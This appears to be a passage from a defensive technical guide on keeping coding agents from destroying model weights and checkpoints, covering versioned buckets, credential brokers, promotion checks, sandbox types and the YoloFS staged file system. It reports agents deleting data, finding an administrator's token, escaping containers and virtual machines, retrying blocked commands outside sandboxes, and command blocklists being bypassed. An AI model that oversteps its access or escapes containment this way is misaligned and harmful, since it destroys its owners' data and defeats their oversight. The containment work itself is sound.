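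Buckets keep no version history, which is often acceptable because most intermediate checkpoints aren't worth keeping. Hugging Face advises moving finished results into a versioned repository. According to its documentation, however, direct copying so far works only from a repository to a bucket, so the team has to download the 140 GB model and upload it again. Until then, the model has no earlier versions to restore. A tool described in Hugging Face's *Changelog* mounts model and dataset repositories as read-only folders but buckets as writable ones, so an `rm` command in the mounted folder could delete the model only while it is still in the bucket.

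Git history can also be erased. Deleting an outdated file from a repository frees no space, because the history still contains it. To free the space, the owner must squash commits, which merges several saved states into one, or otherwise rewrite the history. An agent with permission to do this could remove old weights while carrying out a reasonable request to reduce the storage bill.

With plain synchronisation, the settings determine whether deletions carry over to the backup. Hugging Face's `sync` command leaves extra files at the destination alone by default, but its `--delete` option removes them. The company's documentation recommends a daily `sync` with this option to keep "rolling backups". If an agent deletes a checkpoint at noon, that night's run deletes the backup as well, and the bucket has no old version to restore. Leaving out `--delete` would save the checkpoint, but a damaged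 file would still overwrite the good copy in the backup. Saving each night's backup to a new dated folder avoids both problems but uses more storage.

A snapshot records the state of a whole disk at one moment, usually by storing only the parts that have changed since the last one. It keeps related files together, as a commit does, but misses anything that happens between two snapshots. If snapshots are taken nightly and a training job writes a checkpoint in the morning that an agent deletes in the afternoon, no snapshot will contain it. Snapshots also need protection, as PocketOS found.

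| Method | After an overwrite | After an ordinary deletion | What can end the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versioned S3 bucket | Earlier version remains | Earlier version remains under a marker | Deletion by version ID, a lifecycle rule, loss of the encryption key or account |
| Git-based model repository | Earlier commit remains | Earlier commit remains | Squashed or rewritten history, deletion of the repository |
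| Hugging Face Storage Bucket | Old file is gone | File is gone | There is no history |
| Disk snapshots | State at the last snapshot remains | State at the last snapshot remains | Expiry or deletion of the snapshots |
| Plain synchronisation | The next run copies the damage | The next run copies the deletion, if set to do so | There is no history |

### A folder backed by a versioned bucket

AWS's S3 Files presents a bucket as a writable folder but largely avoids the usual danger of such mounts. AWS's *Understanding how synchronization works* says the linked bucket must have versioning on. S3 Files adds a new version to the bucket when a program edits a file in the folder, and a delete marker when a program deletes one. *Undoing Changes in S3 Files*, an article on AWS's question-and-answer site re:Post, adds that the service never deletes a version by its ID. An agent that runs `rm -rf`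 on the folder therefore hides the files without destroying them, provided it has no other access to the bucket.

The version history doesn't capture every edit, though, because S3 Files waits until a file has gone 60 seconds without a change before copying it to the bucket. Several quick edits therefore become one version. If an agent writes a good file and ruins it half a minute later, only the ruined file reaches the bucket.

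Renaming also takes up extra space. S3 can't rename an object, so S3 Files copies it to a new key and puts a delete marker on the old one. After an agent renames the folder with the 140 GB model, the bucket holds 280 GB. Changing a file's access permissions also takes up space, because S3 Files writes a new version. An agent that renamed the folder every day would add 140 GB a day until a lifecycle rule removed the old copies.

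### What 360 checkpoints cost

In a busy month, the research team might run six of its five-day training jobs in a row. Saving 140 GB of weights to the same key every two hours for those 30 days would create 12 × 30 = 360 versions, or 50.4 TB. S3 stores each version as a complete object rather than a list of changes, so AWS charges for all 50.4 TB.

The trade site Enterprise Storage Forum lists the price in AWS's Ohio region as $0.023 per GB a month for the first 50 TB, which was still the list price for the eastern US in September 2026. According to *Amazon S3*, AWS counts a billed gigabyte as 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than a billion, so the weights count as 130.4 GB. Keeping all 360 versions costs 360 × 130.4 × $0.023, or about $1,080 a month.

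| Rule | Versions kept | Cost per month | How far back the team can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep noncurrent versions for 30 days | 360 | $1,080 | 30 days, in two-hour steps |
| Keep noncurrent versions for 7 days | 85 | $255 | 7 days, in two-hour steps |
| Keep the 12 newest noncurrent versions | 13 | $39 | About one day |
| Keep the 12 newest, plus a separate copy each day for 30 days | 43 | $129 | 30 days, in daily steps after the first |

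The totals are approximate because S3 counts in whole days and may keep surplus versions a little longer. Keeping 13 versions instead of 360 saves about $1,040 a month, but leaves the team only a day to notice a bad checkpoint. The last option looks like the best value, but it needs a scheduled job that copies one checkpoint a day to a new key, because S3's rules can't reduce old versions to one per day.

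Many training programs give every checkpoint its own key, such as `step-2000`. All 360 files are then current versions, so a rule for noncurrent versions doesn't apply to them. The team would also need a rule that expires current objects. In a versioned bucket, that rule only adds delete markers, and the rule for noncurrent versions removes the data later.

Cheaper storage classes don't help with files that the team will soon discard. S3's infrequent-access class costs $0.0125 per GB, but AWS charges for at least 30 days even if the customer deletes the object sooner. The team would therefore pay for a full month of all 360 checkpoints, about $587, even with the rule that keeps only 13. With the same rule, the standard class costs $39.

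Full checkpoints are seven times larger, at 980 GB each. Storing 360 of them would take 352.8 TB and cost about $7,280 a month, including the slightly lower rate above 50 TB. The team would do better to keep a few full checkpoints for crash recovery and save only the weights for the longer history.

The assets most worth protecting cost very little to keep. Storing one copy of the finished model costs $3 a month, and storing the written examples costs about a fifth of a cent, so there is little reason not to lock both for years. Mistakenly locking all 360 checkpoints for ten years, at $1,080 a month, would cost about $130,000.

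Deduplication can reduce the amount stored. Xet, the system behind Hugging Face's repositories and buckets, splits files into chunks and stores identical chunks only once. This works well if most of the model stays frozen during training. If 90% of the weights are frozen and sit together in the file, the first checkpoint takes 140 GB and each of the other 359 adds 14 GB, for a total of about 5.2 TB instead of 50.4 TB. The team could cut storage by about as much without deduplication by saving only the weights that change.

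Full retraining defeats deduplication because it changes weights throughout the file. A 64 KB chunk holds 32,768 weights at 2 bytes each, and changing any one of them produces a new chunk. Even if each weight independently had a 90% chance of staying the same between two checkpoints, the chance of a whole chunk staying the same would be 0.9 to the power of 32,768, which is effectively zero.

Deduplication doesn't lower every customer's bill either. Hugging Face charges Enterprise customers for the deduplicated size of their buckets. It lists a base price of $18 per TB a month for extra private repository storage. At that price, 50.4 TB would cost about $900 a month after the first terabyte, which is included in a paid plan.

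### How long a restore takes

After the team restores a file in the bucket, the GPU machine still has to download it. The restore itself sends no file data over the team's connection, because removing a delete marker moves no data and copying an old version to make it current happens inside S3. The download takes at least the file's size in bits divided by the bandwidth. For the 140 GB weights at 1 gigabit per second, that is 140 × 8 = 1,120 seconds.

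| Data | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 140 GB | 19 minutes | 2 minutes |
| One full checkpoint, 980 GB | 2 hours 11 minutes | 13 minutes |
| All 360 sets of weights, 50.4 TB | 4 days 16 hours | 11 hours 12 minutes |

The team's 32 GPUs cost $96 an hour even when idle, so waiting for a full checkpoint at the slower speed costs about $209. If the GPU provider is outside AWS, AWS may also charge for the transfer. At the $0.09 per GB in an AWS pricing example for Ireland, transferring one full checkpoint would cost about $82, ignoring AWS's free allowance of 100 GB a month. Downloads to AWS's own services in the same region are free.

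Actual restores take longer than the table suggests, and much of the extra time goes on working out what to restore. If an agent has damaged thousands of files, picking the versions by hand is impractical. AWS offers a free sample program, the Rollback Tool, that returns all or part of a bucket, such as a deleted folder or a model split into 30 files, to its state at a chosen time. According to AWS re:Post, the tool can reverse 10 million changes in under an hour. The tool first needs a list of everything in the bucket. This list is available on request for small buckets, but S3's regular inventory report can take up to 48 hours. A live inventory set up in advance cuts the wait to under 15 minutes.

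A team should find out about such delays in a rehearsal rather than an emergency. A rehearsal can also reveal that the only person allowed to read old versions is on holiday, or that a lifecycle rule has been deleting checkpoints sooner than intended. A rehearsal might have exposed the failed backup of *The Challenge* in time.

To test recovery, someone who didn't build the system should restore last week's checkpoint to a separate machine, using only the written instructions. They should then compare the file's checksum, a short number computed from its contents, with the one recorded at upload. A match shows that the file is the one the team saved, but the checkpoint could have been faulty when it was saved, so the tester should also load the model, run a few evaluation questions and resume training for some steps. The instructions should start by switching off the bucket's lifecycle rules,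 as AWS re:Post advises, because S3 could otherwise delete the version the team needs during the restore.

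## How can an agent use weights that it cannot change?

Even a well-rehearsed restore takes time, so it is better to prevent the agent from damaging the model. To fine-tune the model, the research team's agent only needs to read the base weights, train on a disk it can change freely, and hand over the results. The team can allow all of this without letting the agent change or delete any protected version.

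### From the bucket to a read-only folder

The team starts with two AWS accounts. A storage account owns the versioned bucket that holds the base weights and finished models, and the agent's jobs use identities from a separate compute account. Access across accounts requires permission from both, so even an agent with an administrator's token for the compute account can use the bucket only in the ways the storage account allows.

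The job should get exactly the weights the team chose, so its permission covers only one version. AWS's *Bucket policy examples using condition keys* gives two rules for this. One allows a user to fetch versions of a file by ID, and the other denies every ID except the chosen one. If someone later uploads a different model to the same key, the job still receives the original because it requests the original's ID. A model split into 30 files would need a pair of rules for each file, so keeping the 140 GB in one object is simpler.

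The job needs a credential to make that request. A credential broker is a small service that holds a long-lasting credential and uses it to issue temporary, narrower ones. On AWS, the broker requests a session under a role, which is a set of permissions that a program takes on for a limited time. If the broker attaches a session policy, the session has only the permissions that appear in both the role and the policy. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* gives an example in which the role allows reading, uploading and deleting, but the session policy lists only reading and uploading, so the temporary credential can't delete. AWS allows sessions as short as 15 minutes, but the download here takes 19 minutes, so an hour is more practical.

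A download program runs on the GPU machine, outside the agent's sandbox. It uses the credential to fetch the file, then compares the file's checksum with the one the team recorded. The program that starts the sandbox then mounts the folder read-only, so the agent can load the weights from `/models/base` but cannot write there. The team could instead mount the bucket itself, for example with SkyPilot, a tool for running jobs on different clouds that has a read-only setting for S3 buckets. The mounting program would then need valid credentials for the whole five-day run, while a local copy needs them only during the download.

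The agent also gets a scratch disk, mounted as `/scratch`, where it can write and delete freely. The training program saves its checkpoints there first. The team should treat everything on this disk as temporary and wipe it after each run.

### Credentials outside the sandbox

In this arrangement, the agent gets the files but never the credential. An agent that holds a credential can expose it by accident, for example by printing its environment variables to a log, or through prompt injection. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) applies the same principle to agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on groups of machines. The agent sends its requests to separate tool servers, which hold the credentials and never include them in their output. The paper supports this design by reasoning alone and reports no measurements of attacks or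 costs.

Google Cloud's *Create a downscoped short-lived credential* describes a broker for Google's storage service. The broker keeps the root credential and issues tokens with narrower permissions, such as only reading files in one bucket whose names start with a certain prefix. To keep the illustration simple, Google's sample code for the program that receives the tokens also creates them, so a team that copied it into a sandbox would put the root credential in there with the agent. Google also recommends a faster method, in which a client obtains cryptographic material and generates its own tokens, with varying limits, for a set period such as an hour. If that client were inside the sandbox, the agent could choose its own limits.

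Hiding a credential from the agent's code is weaker than keeping it out of the sandbox. In Agent Sandbox's *Coding Agent on Agent-Sandbox and LangGraph*, a Kubernetes example, the process that runs generated code inherits only three environment variables by default, so it doesn't receive the Hugging Face token. But on Linux, a process can usually read the starting environment of another process run by the same user, so the generated code could still find the token if the parent process has it and runs as that user. The team also has to block the local address from which some cloud machines issue tokens to any program that requests one.

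A token left in the project's code can defeat these restrictions. The storage service grants a token's permissions to whoever presents it, so an agent that finds an administrator's token in a repository has the administrator's permissions. The PocketOS agent found its token in much the same way. The owner has to revoke an exposed token, because even after the file is deleted, the agent can still read the token in Git's history.

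Baseten's *Data and storage*, a hosting company's guide, warns developers to keep keys in a secrets manager and out of configuration files, but someone will eventually forget. A permanent key left in a file may still work a year later, so using tokens that expire after an hour limits the damage. The team could also set bucket rules that reject administrators' requests from the GPU machines' network addresses.

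### An intake area for new checkpoints

When a checkpoint is ready, the training job puts it in an outbox folder on the scratch disk. An upload program outside the sandbox copies it to a versioned intake bucket, using a credential that can only add files there.

In S3, permission to upload normally includes permission to replace an existing file, and programs that read that file's name would then get the new one. The team can prevent this with a header (an extra line in the request) called `If-None-Match`. AWS's *How to prevent object overwrites with conditional writes* explains that S3 then accepts the upload only if the name isn't taken. AWS's *Enforce conditional writes on Amazon S3 buckets* shows how to require the header for every upload. The team should write this as a rule that denies uploads without the header, because a rule that only allows uploads with it doesn't stop an identity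 that has general upload permission from another rule.

S3 receives a 140 GB file in parts and doesn't check whether the name is taken until it assembles them. An upload to a taken name therefore fails only after 19 minutes of sending data. Names that include the run and the training step, such as `run-17/step-2000`, make such collisions rare.

AWS also warns that S3's copy request fails in a bucket with this requirement, whether or not the request includes the header. Restoring a file by copying an old version over it may therefore fail, and so may renaming a file through a mounted folder. The team should apply the requirement only to the intake bucket, because promotion involves copying files into the protected one. Google's storage service doesn't need this requirement. According to Google Cloud, replacing a file there takes permission both to create and to delete, so an identity that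 can only create files can't overwrite any.

The intake bucket needs a lifecycle rule to stop it from filling up. If the job uploads 140 GB of weights every two hours and a full 980 GB checkpoint once a day, it adds 2,660 GB a day. Keeping 14 days of this takes about 37 TB and costs roughly $800 a month.

### Promotion into the protected bucket

A promotion service checks submitted checkpoints and copies the ones that pass into the protected bucket. It runs on a separate machine under its own identity. The agent must not be able to edit the service's code or settings, since editing them would give it the service's permissions.

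The service first records the submitted file's version ID and SHA-256 hash, a checksum that nobody can practically reproduce with a different file. Every later step uses this ID and hash, so the service copies the same file it tested.

Next, the service checks the file's format. It reads the list of tensors, the named blocks of numbers that make up the weights, and checks that their names, shapes and number types match the base model. It also checks that the file has the expected length and contains no invalid values. This quickly catches truncated files and most placeholder data.

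The service then tests the model on questions that the agent has never seen. Suppose the current model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly and the service requires 77% from a new one. An equally good model would fail less than 1% of the time, but a model with a true accuracy of 76% would pass about one time in four. If a job submits 12 of these weaker models in a day and their results vary independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.76¹², or about 96%. The real chance would be lower because successive checkpoints make similar mistakes. The team should still limit the number of submissions and avoid giving the agent exact scores, which it could use to tune a model to the test.

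A checkpoint that passes goes into the protected bucket under a new key, and the bucket applies a one-year retention lock by default. The checkpoint isn't in production yet, because the serving system, which runs the model for users, loads the version whose ID is in a configuration file in Git. The promotion service proposes a change to that file and attaches the hash and the test results, and a person decides whether to accept it.

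The approval has to apply to that exact version. Podala Narasimha ties each approval to a hash of the requested action and gives it an expiry date, so nobody can reuse it for another action. Six training runs a month should produce about six requests, few enough for someone to read properly instead of approving them out of habit.

### Checkpoint files that run code

If loading a checkpoint can run code, promotion again gives the agent an indirect route to the protected files. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, traditionally saves checkpoints in Python's pickle format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding objects, and those instructions can call almost any Python function. A file from the agent's sandbox could therefore run a command with the promotion service's permissions as soon as the service loaded it, before the first test question.

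The safetensors format, which Hugging Face developed, holds only data and has no instruction that starts a program. The first eight bytes give the length of the header, which lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file is the tensors' numbers. A bug in the loading program could still cause trouble. The promotion service should accept only safetensors files and a short list of plain settings files. It should reject Python files because some models come with their own code, which the loading library runs if the user allows it.

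Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default refused to load pickle files that call functions outside an approved list. This restriction is a useful second safeguard but a poor substitute for a safe format, because a flaw in earlier versions let a crafted file run code even with the restriction on.

Full checkpoints often contain more than tensors, so they are harder to convert from pickle format. The team can leave them in that format if only the agent's own sandbox loads them, because any code in the file then runs with permissions the agent already has. The promotion service should also run its tests in a sandbox without credentials and take only the scores from it.

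### Permissions in the finished design

The table shows what each party can do. The agent's row includes what the download and upload programs do on its behalf.

| Identity | Read | Add | Overwrite | Delete a version | Change retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's job | One version of the base weights; its own run's checkpoints | New files in the intake bucket | No | No | No |
| Promotion service | Intake and protected buckets | New files in the protected bucket | Only by adding a newer version | No | No |
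| Serving system | The approved version | No | No | No | No |
| Administrator | Everything | Yes | Only by adding a newer version | Only after the lock ends | Can lengthen a lock but not shorten it |

The administrator's row assumes that the locks use S3's compliance mode.

The protected bucket can also have a rule that denies deletion to everyone. AWS gives an example of such a rule and explains that an explicit denial overrides any permission a role has. This guards against a careless change to one role. An administrator could still edit the rule, so the administrator's credential should never be on a machine where agents run.

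### Four failures

If the agent runs `rm -rf /scratch /models` during a clean-up, the command fails on the base weights but empties the scratch disk. The newest weights in the intake bucket are at most two hours and 19 minutes old, including the 19-minute upload, so continuing from them costs up to about $220 in repeated GPU time. To resume training exactly as it was, the team needs the last full checkpoint. The job uploads one a day, and each upload takes more than two hours, so in the worst case the team repeats about 26 hours of training at a cost of $2,500. If the training program is still running, it also has the weights in GPU memory and may be able to save them again.

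In the second case, the agent overwrites the checkpoint for step 2,000 with output from a failed test. If the upload program has already sent the good file, the intake copy is safe, because S3 rejects a second upload to that name. Otherwise the program uploads the bad file under that name, and the team has to return to the previous checkpoint, losing two hours of training worth $192. The loss grows if nobody notices and training continues from the bad file. At worst, the team repeats the entire run for $11,520.

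In the third failure, the agent's script sends S3 a request to delete the base weights. The script has no credential, so S3 rejects the request. Even with the download program's credential, the request would fail because the session lacks permission to delete. If someone had added that permission by mistake, the rule on the bucket would still block the deletion.

Finally, the agent submits a defective checkpoint for promotion. A truncated file fails the format check and a badly broken model fails the test questions, so the team loses only the computing time for the tests. A subtler defect could pass, such as poor answers in a language that the questions don't cover. If the reviewer then approves the model, users get those answers until somebody notices. The previous model is still in the protected bucket, so the team can restore it by changing the configuration file back, although this doesn't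 undo the bad answers users have already received. The serving system needs 2 to 19 minutes to download the old weights.

### Existing arrangements

Tensorlake, a company that provides sandboxes for agents, offers a product that covers the read-only part of this design. A person or program outside the sandboxes publishes files to a versioned file system, which agents mount read-only. The agents write their outputs to a separate mount. A read-only mount can update automatically when the file system changes or stay pinned to one permanent snapshot. Automatic updates suit the manuals and tools that Tensorlake gives as examples, but they would be a mistake for base weights, because one bad upload could reach every running job. Pinned mounts are always read-only, and Tensorlake does not delete a snapshot while a sandbox has it pinned. The team would still need its own checks on what the agents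 produce.

*Run AI workloads on any cloud, store on Hugging Face* (Jha, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a set-up closer to the running example. SkyPilot finds a machine with free GPUs, then mounts a Hugging Face model repository read-only and a writable bucket for checkpoints. In a fine-tuning test on three clouds, a model with 4 billion parameters was ready to train in about 30 seconds, because the mount fetches only the data that a program reads. Checkpoints of 8.43 GB went to the bucket at 112 to 168 MB per second. At those speeds, saving the research team's 140 GB would take 14 to 21 minutes.

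Credentials are the weak point because the job receives the user's Hugging Face token. In the test, the base model belonged to its publisher, Qwen, so an ordinary user's token couldn't change it. If the team owned the base model and the token could write to its repository, an agent could change or delete the model through Hugging Face's interface despite the read-only mount. Giving each task its own token would help, but an add-only intake area needs finer permissions than the read or write access that Hugging Face's *S3 Compatibility* describes for bucket keys.

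The configuration in the post also describes its dataset as pinned to a revision, but it names `main`, a branch that moves forward with each new commit. The data can therefore change between runs. Hugging Face's mounting tool accepts a specific revision, and the identifier of a single commit would be the safest choice. The checkpoints go to one of Hugging Face's unversioned buckets. According to Hugging Face, buckets don't accept pull requests as repositories do. A pull request is a proposed change that somebody else reviews before it takes effect, so a team could use one to promote a finished model to a repository.

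Podala Narasimha uses pull requests for changes to running systems. A rule on the Kubernetes server rejects an agent's request to delete a workload (a running application) and returns a message with instructions to open a pull request instead. The agent can open one without permission because the change takes effect only after a person accepts it and a deployment program applies it. Since the server enforces the rule, it also applies to an agent that bypasses the tool servers and calls Kubernetes directly with a stolen agent token.

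The rule as printed covers two kinds of workload but not the storage volumes attached to them, so a team would need another rule to protect those volumes. It also applies only to accounts in the agents' own group, while the tool servers that normally make the changes have accounts in a different group. The paper's full design extends such rules to the tool servers.

An agent can still propose a harmful change that looks reasonable, and Podala Narasimha acknowledges that the protection then depends on the quality of the review. A reviewer can read a ten-line configuration change and judge it directly, but nobody can judge a model by reading its 70 billion weights, so the person who approves a new model has to rely on its test results.

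## What do containers, virtual machines and staged file systems confine?

Permissions on the bucket protect the research team's stored models, but the agent's commands still run on a machine with its own files, programs and operating system. A sandbox limits how much of that machine, called the host, the commands can reach. Sandboxes differ in how much they share with the host, and this determines which software must be free of serious flaws for the limits to hold.

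### Containers

The kernel is the core of an operating system. A program must make a system call to have the kernel open a file, start another program or send data over the network. On Linux, a container is a group of ordinary programs with a restricted view of the system. The kernel gives them their own file tree, list of running programs and network connections. It can also cap their memory and processor time, and a filter called seccomp can block system calls that the programs shouldn't need.

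If the team gives the agent's container only the base weights and a scratch disk, a mistaken command can't delete a colleague's home directory, because no path in the container leads there. The agent also can't see the upload program, which runs outside the container, so it can't stop the program or search the program's memory for a credential.

The programs in the container still use the host's kernel, however, and a flaw in any part of it that they can reach might give them control of the whole machine. The software that sets up the container can also have flaws. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) lists one, since patched, in runc, the program that starts containers for many agent sandboxes, which let a malicious container reach the host's files. Wrong settings can be just as harmful. In one benchmark in Rashidi's survey, capable models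 find and exploit weaknesses in the containers they are placed in. The testers planted those weaknesses, so this is only weak evidence about well-configured containers.

Containers usually start in about a second, and most programs in them run at nearly full speed. They can use a GPU through the host's driver, which is convenient for training but adds a large, complicated piece of code shared with the host.

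### Sandboxes with their own kernel

gVisor, which Google developed, is an ordinary program that stands in for the kernel. It handles most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of requests to the host. An attacker would normally have to break gVisor first and then find a flaw in the host's kernel that those few requests can trigger. gVisor isn't flawless either. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, cite earlier research on vulnerabilities in its network code.

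gVisor makes system calls slower. Preparing a dataset of a million small files takes at least three million system calls, to open, read and close each file, whereas the arithmetic of training takes few. The sandbox could therefore slow the team's data preparation badly but hardly affect its training.

A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel. A program on the host, the virtual machine monitor, gives it simulated hardware such as a disk and a network card. A microVM is a stripped-down version with a small kernel and few simulated devices, so it starts quickly and exposes less code to attack. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) points out that even an agent that controls the kernel inside a microVM has to get through the monitor to reach the host. AWS uses its own microVM software, Firecracker, to run customers' code. This isolation holds only if the monitor and the parts of the host's kernel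 and processor that support virtual machines are sound. Each microVM needs memory for its kernel, and it can use a GPU only if the host hands the device over, which not all microVM software supports.

The host can read and change everything inside an ordinary virtual machine. In a hardware-isolated, or confidential, virtual machine, the processor prevents this by keeping the host out of the machine's memory. The machine can also produce a signed statement of which software it started with, which someone elsewhere can check before sending it secrets. These protections depend on the processor, its built-in software and the programs inside the machine all being sound. They protect a tenant from the host but don't by themselves confine an agent, which can still delete the team's models if it has an administrator's token.

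| Sandbox | What it shares with the host | What has to be sound | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Kernel and drivers | Host kernel, container software, settings | Little |
| gVisor | A small part of the kernel's functions | gVisor, and the host kernel behind it | Slower system calls; some programs don't work |
| MicroVM | Processor and a few simulated devices | Virtual machine monitor and the host's support for it | Memory for a second kernel; GPU access is harder |
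| Hardware-isolated virtual machine | Processor; the host schedules the machine but can't read its memory | Processor, its built-in software, programs inside the machine | Special hardware; slower exchange with the outside |

Abdollahi and colleagues note that agents have escaped from both containers and virtual machines by exploiting flaws and wrong settings. A stronger sandbox makes an escape harder but not impossible.

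The research team's need for GPUs limits its options. The team could run the agent in a microVM without a GPU and send training jobs to containers on the GPU machine. But the agent writes the training code, so those containers need limits as strict as the agent's own.

### Mounts and the blast radius

A sandbox protects only the files that the team keeps out of it. Suppose a team member starts a container and mounts her home directory as a writable folder so that the agent can find her settings. The container and the host now share the same files, so if the agent runs `rm -rf` on the folder, it deletes her code, her SSH key and perhaps the only copy of the $200,000 examples from the host. The agent can do this without escaping the container or breaking any rule, and a microVM with the same mount wouldn't prevent it.

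Products that isolate the agent well often mount a writable folder by default. SideKernel, Prasakis's microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, automatically mounts the folder in which the user starts it. The agent can read, edit or destroy anything in that folder, which Prasakis lists as an accepted risk. Docker's microVM product also lets the agent edit the user's working files directly unless the user chooses a separate Git branch and folder.

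Mounting only the project folder is much better than mounting the home directory, but it leaves the project's files exposed. Most of the damage in the misuse reports that Zhong and colleagues collected was inside the project, where an agent can do harm without escaping its sandbox. A plain container with read-only weights and a scratch disk protects against accidents better than a microVM with a writable home directory.

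The host should share the folder with the virtual machine as read-only, so that the host itself rejects writes whatever the guest's kernel does. If the team makes the folder read-only only inside the virtual machine, an agent that takes over that machine's kernel can make it writable again.

### Sandboxes in six coding agents

Many coding agents come with their own sandbox, which usually wraps each shell command and shares the host's kernel. Of the six products Zhong and colleagues compared in early 2026, only Codex and Cursor turned their sandboxes on by default, and both offered to rerun a command outside the sandbox if it failed inside. In 41 of the 290 reports, the sandbox was missing, switched off or ineffective.

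The companies' own documentation gives more recent defaults for several of these products.

| Product | Sandbox by default | As of | When a command can't run inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off | October 2026 | The agent may retry it outside; approval depends on the mode |
| Codex | On; project writable, network off | June 2026 | Codex asks for approval |
| Cursor | On | Early 2026 | In Auto-review mode (June 2026), a classifier allows it, refuses it or asks the user |
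| GitHub Copilot | Off | 2026 | Depends on the user's settings |
| Gemini CLI | Off | Early 2026 | No standard offer to rerun it outside |
| OpenCode | None | Early 2026 | Does not apply |

A sandbox may not cover everything an agent does. Anthropic says Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and the programs they start, but not to the built-in tools for reading and editing files, which follow separate permission rules. If the sandbox can't start because a component is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without it by default. A team can set `failIfUnavailable` to make the program stop instead. To put all the tools behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code in a container or its separate sandbox program.

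Claude may also retry a failed command with a request to run it outside the sandbox. The user has to approve this in manual mode, but the retry runs without approval in the mode that bypasses permissions. A rule that allows a command also approves its retry, so a user who once allowed all `curl` commands may never be asked to approve one. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false disables unsandboxed retries.

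Codex has stricter defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its commands can normally write only to the project and temporary folders and have no network access. The `.git` folder at the top of the project is read-only, which protects the kind of saved history that the clean-up script destroyed in the options-data project. Checkpoints elsewhere in the project folder remain writable.

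GitHub Copilot's local sandbox is off by default in the command line. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises users of that editor to turn sandboxing on, and notes that the Copilot sandbox allows outgoing network access by default. A sandbox with that setting can stop a command from deleting local files but still let it send a deletion request to a storage service. Anthropic argues that agents need limits on both file and network access, because an agent that can change system files may be able to lift its own network limits.

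Cursor lets the agent's sandboxed commands read and write in the project while limiting their access elsewhere. If a command needs more access, a classifier, a program that judges whether an action looks safe, can let it run outside the sandbox without asking the user, according to a copy of Cursor's documentation hosted by Tech Dev Notes (2026). Claude Code and Codex offer similar automatic reviews. These reviews spare users many questions, but they make the boundary depend on a model's judgement of a command, whose text may reveal little about what it does.

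Lists of forbidden commands can also be bypassed. Rashidi describes a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub in which between 69% and 98.6% failed, depending on the kind of bypass. The software around the agent can also contain ordinary security flaws. Contestants at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in 2026 demonstrated flaws in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

### Why people switch sandboxes off

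Users usually turn off the sandbox because it blocks real work. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that prevented agents from running tests or using a GPU. In *The configuration settings for sandboxing and auto-run are lacking*, a user on Cursor's forum complained that every test failed because the tests needed a local database outside the sandbox. In *How do I disable sandbox when agent wants to run commands?*, another user objected to getting a sandbox without asking for one, and the reply explained how to turn it off.

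Prasakis surveyed 80 people. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38.2%) ran them in a sandbox, 7 had stopped doing so, and 35 never had. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, 8 had trouble with networking, 8 disliked having to set up their tools again, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files. Prasakis treats the survey as informal. He recruited people through his own contacts and university forums, and a third of the respondents worked in security, so sandbox use among ordinary users may well be lower.

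SideKernel is meant to remove these obstacles. It carries over the user's Claude Code set-up and keeps the login credential outside the microVM, where a separate program adds it to requests. SideKernel and Docker's product each passed 19 of 23 tests, the highest score of the products compared. However, Prasakis wrote both SideKernel and the tests, which measured convenience, not resistance to attack.

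The team should expect the sandbox to interfere with the fine-tuning agent's work. It can give the sandbox access to the GPU and the scratch disk before the first run, so that nobody has to switch off the whole sandbox to start a training job. Administrators can also prevent users from switching it off. In its own use of Codex, for example, OpenAI permits only the read-only mode and the mode that limits writing to approved folders.

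### YoloFS and staged changes

A sandbox has to allow or refuse a change immediately, whereas a staged file system can keep the original file and let the agent carry on as if the change had happened. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a staged file system for Linux. It sits between the agent and the ordinary file system and puts every change in a separate layer. The original files change only when the user commits the contents of that layer.

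If the agent deletes `best.safetensors` and edits `train.py` while YoloFS is running, YoloFS marks the model as deleted in its own record of the folder and stores the edited script in the layer. The agent then sees the edited script and no model, but both original files are still on the disk. The user can list the changes with `yolo diff`, then commit them or discard them all. This works for shell commands as well as built-in tools, because YoloFS handles the file changes themselves and doesn't need to interpret the command.

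YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every operation, so the agent can undo a mistake it notices several steps later. YoloFS keeps the undone steps. A user can still inspect them, and the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake.

YoloFS protects secrets by controlling access before files are read. Each file or folder can have one of five settings: allow, read-only, deny, hidden or ask. A folder's setting applies to everything in it unless a file or subfolder has its own. The default, "ask", pauses the program until the user decides. The user can turn that decision into a rule for the whole folder. The research team could make the base weights read-only, hide the evaluation data and ask about everything outside the project.

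### Tests of YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues designed 11 small projects in which a routine command does hidden damage. In one, a program meant to check the code for errors deletes source files. Some of the commands were short scripts that the agent could read, while others ran through several layers of scripts or were compiled programs without source code. The researchers tested Claude Code with and without YoloFS, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 both times, and tested three other agents without YoloFS.

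| Agent | Result in the 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Reversed the damage in 8; accepted it in 3, where the changes remained uncommitted |
| Claude Code alone | Did the damage in 10; asked the user in 1 |
| Codex | Asked the user in all 11 |
| Copilot | Did the damage in 10; asked the user in 1 |
| Gemini CLI | Did the damage in 9; failed to run the command in 2 |

With YoloFS, the agent saw a list of changed files after each command. It had no instructions to look for damage but usually noticed it, for example when a formatting tool had deleted documents. In three cases, the agent accepted the damage because it looked like part of the task. For example, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent considered normal. The user could still have rejected these changes, but the experiment didn't test whether real users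 would have noticed them.

Codex avoided immediate damage because its sandbox blocked each command, but it then asked to run the command outside the sandbox. A user who trusted the command's name would probably have agreed, so the 11 cases in which Codex asked should not all count as successes.

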